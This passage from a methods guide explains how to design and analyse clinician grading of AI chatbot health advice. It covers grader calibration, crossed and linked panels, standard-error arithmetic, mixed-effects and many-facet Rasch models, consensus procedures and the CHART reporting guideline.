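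Calibration can also lead graders to make the same mistake. Suppose six graders read the reply that tells a patient with probable arteritis to see a doctor in the next week or two. Four pass it and two fail it, so 7 of the 15 possible pairs of graders agree (47%). The senior physician leading the session then says that a week or two is normal for a new headache. All six pass the next reply of this kind, and agreement rises to 100%, even though a patient who follows the advice could still go blind.

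To check that calibration does more than make graders agree, specialists from outside the panel can add known errors to some replies, and the investigators can leave a few of those replies out of the calibration discussion. If graders agree more afterward but catch no more of the errors, they have only learned to match one another.

Calibration is unlikely to remove differences in graders' severity. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, note that neither rewriting mark sheets nor training examiners has greatly reduced the differences between examiners of medical students. The study design therefore has to account for the differences that remain.

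### Have the same graders mark everything

Suppose the AI's cardiology and dermatology replies are equally good, but seniors give 0.4 points more than juniors to everything they read. The average marks would be:

| Graders | Cardiology replies | Dermatology replies |
|---|---|---|
| Seniors | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Juniors | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If seniors grade only cardiology and give it an average of 4.4, while juniors grade only dermatology and give it 4.0, the hospital concludes that the AI is worse at dermatology. In a crossed design, equal numbers of seniors and juniors grade both specialties. Each specialty then averages 4.2, and the false gap between them disappears. The 0.4-point difference appears between seniors and juniors instead.

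Crossing doesn't remove a difference that affects only one specialty. If seniors were generous in cardiology but not in dermatology, their scores would be 4.4 and 4.0, and cardiology would still score 0.2 points higher overall. But the investigators could see that the whole gap came from the seniors. Crossing also doesn't show whether the seniors' or the juniors' marks are closer to the truth.

Each grader should see the replies in a different random order. Someone who has just read a reply that mentions a drug interaction will look for one in the next reply. In *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation*, two physicians and three nurses each scored every answer from six chatbots, but the researchers did not formally randomise the order of the answers to each question. One chatbot may have benefited repeatedly from its place in the sequence.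 Radiology studies often separate two readings of the same case by at least a month so that readers are less likely to remember it. The hospital should also hide which system wrote each reply and ask graders to guess the system once they have finished scoring.

Having every clinician grade every answer takes a lot of their time and can force them to grade outside their competence. Guo and colleagues used a less demanding design, in which three of the six clinicians marked each of the 288 answers and nobody marked their own. If a hospital uses this design, the same graders should mark both systems' replies to a case.

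### Link panels that cannot grade the same replies

Two panels that must work separately can still score a small common set. *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* (Yeates, Maluf and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach in a clinical exam for 126 medical students at two hospitals 37 miles apart. Eight groups of examiners each examined different students. The researchers filmed a few students at each of the 16 stations and asked every examiner to score four videos from the station they had examined. Because examiners at the same station scored the same performances, consistent differences between their video scores suggested that some were more severe than others.

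Students marked by examiner group 5 had the lowest average mark, but group 3 appeared to be the strictest based on the video scores. A student of a given ability would have scored 1.85 points more, out of 27, with the most lenient group than with group 3. Correcting for this moved 26.9% of students up or down the ranking by at least a tenth of the class, but changed the pass-or-fail result of only one student. The correction is uncertain because examiners completed only 242 of the 512 video scores requested.

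Correcting scores for differences in examiner strictness can also make them less accurate. Yeates and McCray tested correction in simulated exams where they knew every student's true score. It removed up to 71% of the error when average strictness at two schools differed by 20% of the scale. When the schools' examiners were equally strict on average, correction barely helped and sometimes made scores worse, because the model was mostly correcting for random error.

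The large differences did not show up in the raw marks, because the simulated school with the better students also had the stricter examiners. The same could happen if a strict cardiology panel graded excellent replies and a lenient dermatology panel graded mediocre ones. It is therefore worth having both panels grade some of the same replies, even if their averages look alike. Investigators should always report the difference in severity, but correct for it only if it is clearly larger than its margin of error.

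### How many graders and how many cases?

When every grader marks every case once, the standard error of one system's average score is roughly:

√(case variance ÷ cases + severity variance ÷ graders + residual variance ÷ (cases × graders))

The case variance measures how much the quality of the system's replies varies from case to case. The residual contains two terms from the earlier model of a score, the grader-by-case interaction and momentary variation. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.6 points for cases, 0.3 for severity and 0.7 for the residual. Squaring these gives variances of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.49.

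| Graders | Cases | Marks needed | Case part | Severity part | Residual part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 0.0072 | 0.0300 | 0.0033 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 500 | 1,500 | 0.0007 | 0.0300 | 0.0003 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 50 | 600 | 0.0072 | 0.0075 | 0.0008 | 0.12 |

Recruiting nine more graders reduces the error far more than using ten times as many cases, which hardly helps, and it requires less than half as many marks. With 12 graders, differences between cases and differences in grader severity contribute about equally to the error, so the hospital would then gain from adding either cases or graders.

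The first few extra graders usually help most. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that the reliability of essay scores rose most when a second grader joined the first.

Some criteria also need more graders than others. If *r* is the reliability of one grader and *R* is the reliability the investigators want from the average, then:

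graders needed = *R*(1 - *r*) ÷ (*r*(1 - *R*))

In the diabetes study, *r* was 0.324 for empathy and 0.087 for clinical accuracy. To reach 0.7, a panel would need about 5 graders for empathy and 25 for accuracy. The answers may have differed little in accuracy, which would make them hard to rank. Even so, a panel large enough to rank answers by empathy may be far too small to rank them by accuracy.

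### What cancels when the same graders compare two systems

A small panel is better at comparing two systems than at judging how good either one is, because a harsh or lenient grader shifts both systems' scores equally.

When two systems answer the same messages, differences in case difficulty cancel only in part. A vague message makes any reply harder to write, and that shared difficulty drops out of the comparison. But one system may be better with vague messages and the other with medication questions, and that variation remains. If half of the case variance is shared and half is specific to each system, the standard error of the difference between their scores for 50 cases is 0.27 with a separate panel of three grading each system, and 0.12 with one panel of three grading both.

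A grader's preference for one system does not cancel out when the systems are compared. One physician may prefer system A's short replies, while another prefers system B's warmer ones. If the gap between the systems varies from grader to grader with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the single panel's standard error rises from 0.12 to 0.21. Even with 500 cases, the standard error would be 0.18, because individual preferences average out only over more graders.

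The standard error doesn't reflect a preference that all the graders share, such as one for longer replies, so the wordier system could win by a precise but misleading margin.

### Mixed-effects models

Few studies have a score from every grader for every case, so investigators usually fit a statistical model instead of comparing raw averages. A *mixed-effects model* separates the differences the study set out to measure (fixed effects) from variation among the sampled graders and cases (random effects). For the hospital, the choice of system is a fixed effect. Each grader's severity is a random effect, which the model treats as a draw from a wider population of graders.

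This helps when graders mark different numbers of replies. If a grader marks only five replies and averages a point below the other graders, the model moves its estimate of that grader's severity toward the average, because part of the gap may be due to chance. It moves the estimate less for a grader with the same gap over 200 replies.

The results depend on which random effects the model includes. Guo and colleagues gave each case and each grader a random *intercept*, which shifts the scores of the AI's and the clinicians' answers equally. They estimated that the AI led by 0.78 points (95% interval 0.69 to 0.87). But a model with only these intercepts assumes that the AI's lead is the same for every grader, while adding a random *slope* would let the lead vary.

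The published figures don't show how much the AI's lead varied among the six clinicians. If the standard deviation were 0.4 points, the interval would run from about 0.36 to 1.20. The AI would still be ahead, but the size of its lead when scored by a new panel would be much less certain.

### Many-facet Rasch models

Mixed-effects models of this kind treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but a *many-facet Rasch model*, such as the one for British medical examiners, lets those steps differ. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to ratings of summaries, replacing the candidate's ability with the summary's quality and the task's difficulty with the criterion's. The model puts quality, grader severity and difficulty on one scale, in units of log odds called logits. Suppose a grader is equally likely to give a reply a 3 or a 4. For a grader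 one logit stricter, the odds of a 4 over a 3 fall from 1 to 0.37, which means a 27% chance of giving the 4 when choosing between those two marks.

The model can help find unusual graders as well as strict ones. After fitting it, investigators compare each actual mark with the predicted one. Large differences suggest that a grader is erratic or is using a different standard. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted these models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech. The language models differed from human graders in severity and in how they used the rating scale. Sachdeva and Boudol argue that standard evaluations would largely hide such differences.

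Rasch models usually give each grader a single severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the common assumption that severity stays the same for every subject and throughout the grading. A physician who is strict only in dermatology, or who grows lenient after 100 replies, would violate this assumption. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends monitoring severity because it can drift. The hospital could do this by mixing in, at intervals, a few replies that the grader has already scored.

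A mixed-effects model is better for estimating how the results might change with new graders, while a standard Rasch model is better for examining the study's own graders and the steps of the scale. The choice matters less for yes-or-no criteria, because a mixed-effects model of the odds can have almost the same equation as a Rasch model.

### When the panel is too small for either model

A study with three graders has only three severity values from which to estimate how much graders in general vary, and no choice of statistical model can make up for having so few. If those three values have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the 95% interval for the standard deviation in the wider population of graders runs from 0.16 to 1.9 points. With 12 graders and the same estimate, it runs from 0.21 to 0.51.

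Neither model can separate the effect of a profession from the effect of the individual when only one person represents that profession. In *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation*, a social worker, a nurse practitioner and a physician each graded all 27 conversations about social needs between a chatbot and patients played by a social worker. This crossed design shows fairly well how those three people differed, but it can't show whether the differences come from their professions. The mpox panel was only slightly better for comparing professions, because a two-sided rank test comparing its two physicians with its three nurses could never give a p-value below 0.2.

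Some analyses ignore variation between graders. Kapoor and colleagues averaged the three radiologists' marks for each answer and tested for differences across the 20 questions. That was reasonable with so few graders, but their p-values reflect only how the result might change with other questions, not with other radiologists.

A small panel can still report each grader's preference. If the two systems were equal, three graders would all prefer the same one by chance 25% of the time, and six graders would about 3% of the time.

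### Consensus or the spread of opinion?

Many teams settle disagreements before they report a score, as Tam and colleagues recommend. This works well when a grader has overlooked something. If one grader missed the sentence telling a patient to stop a drug, a colleague can point it out and the grader can correct the mark.

Consensus is less suitable when graders disagree about medicine or about acceptable risk. A resident who has noticed a real danger may give way to a confident consultant, and the only useful objection will then be missing from the final score. In the German study of ChatGPT's answers, physicians flagged 16 answers as potentially harmful, and a majority vote would have cleared 15 of them, whether or not the flags were justified.

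If a study reports only the spread, such as "four of six clinicians would send it", a hospital can't tell from that alone whether to send the reply. Some of the spread is also error, which readers can't distinguish from reasoned objections.

The safest procedure is to record each grader's independent marks before any discussion, then let graders read one another's reasons and change their own marks if persuaded. An outside specialist can settle questions of fact, but graders need not agree on matters of judgment. The report should give both sets of marks, along with any unresolved warning of serious harm. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, a study of advice on bacterial vaginosis, followed part of this sequence. Its agreement figures reflect independent judgment because the researchers calculated them from the clinicians' separate scores, before the panel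 settled its differences.

### What CHART requires

The main reporting guideline for studies of this kind is the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), presented in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025). Huo, Collins and colleagues developed it after surveying 531 people and holding meetings with a panel of 48. It covers studies of chatbots that summarise clinical evidence or give health advice, and its checklist has 12 items divided into 39 subitems.

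Researchers who follow CHART must define the standard for a successful answer and describe how they evaluated the answers. They must state the number and characteristics of the evaluators, describe any patient or public involvement, and say whether evaluators were blinded to the chatbot's identity. They must also explain how they chose the sample size and describe their statistical methods.

These requirements would fix some common omissions, but a study can meet them and still have a weak design. For example, a team that did not mask its graders complies by reporting that it did not. Huo and colleagues state that CHART is for reporting studies, not for judging their quality.

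The checklist also leaves out much of what a reader needs to judge whether scores will transfer. It has no specific item for how graders trained, how well they agreed before discussion, which graders marked which replies, or whether they could guess the source. A study could report graders' "characteristics" as years of experience, specialty and workplace, or only as "three physicians". Huo and colleagues describe sample size as the number of chatbot responses, although the number of graders mattered more in the worked example.

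The hospital could fill most of these gaps by publishing a data file with one row for every mark. Each row would identify the grader by code and record the grader's role, experience and setting, the case, the system, the criterion, the position in the grading order, the mark before and after discussion, and the grader's guess about the source. Another team could then estimate the graders' severity, or have its own panel grade some of the same replies and link the two sets of scores.
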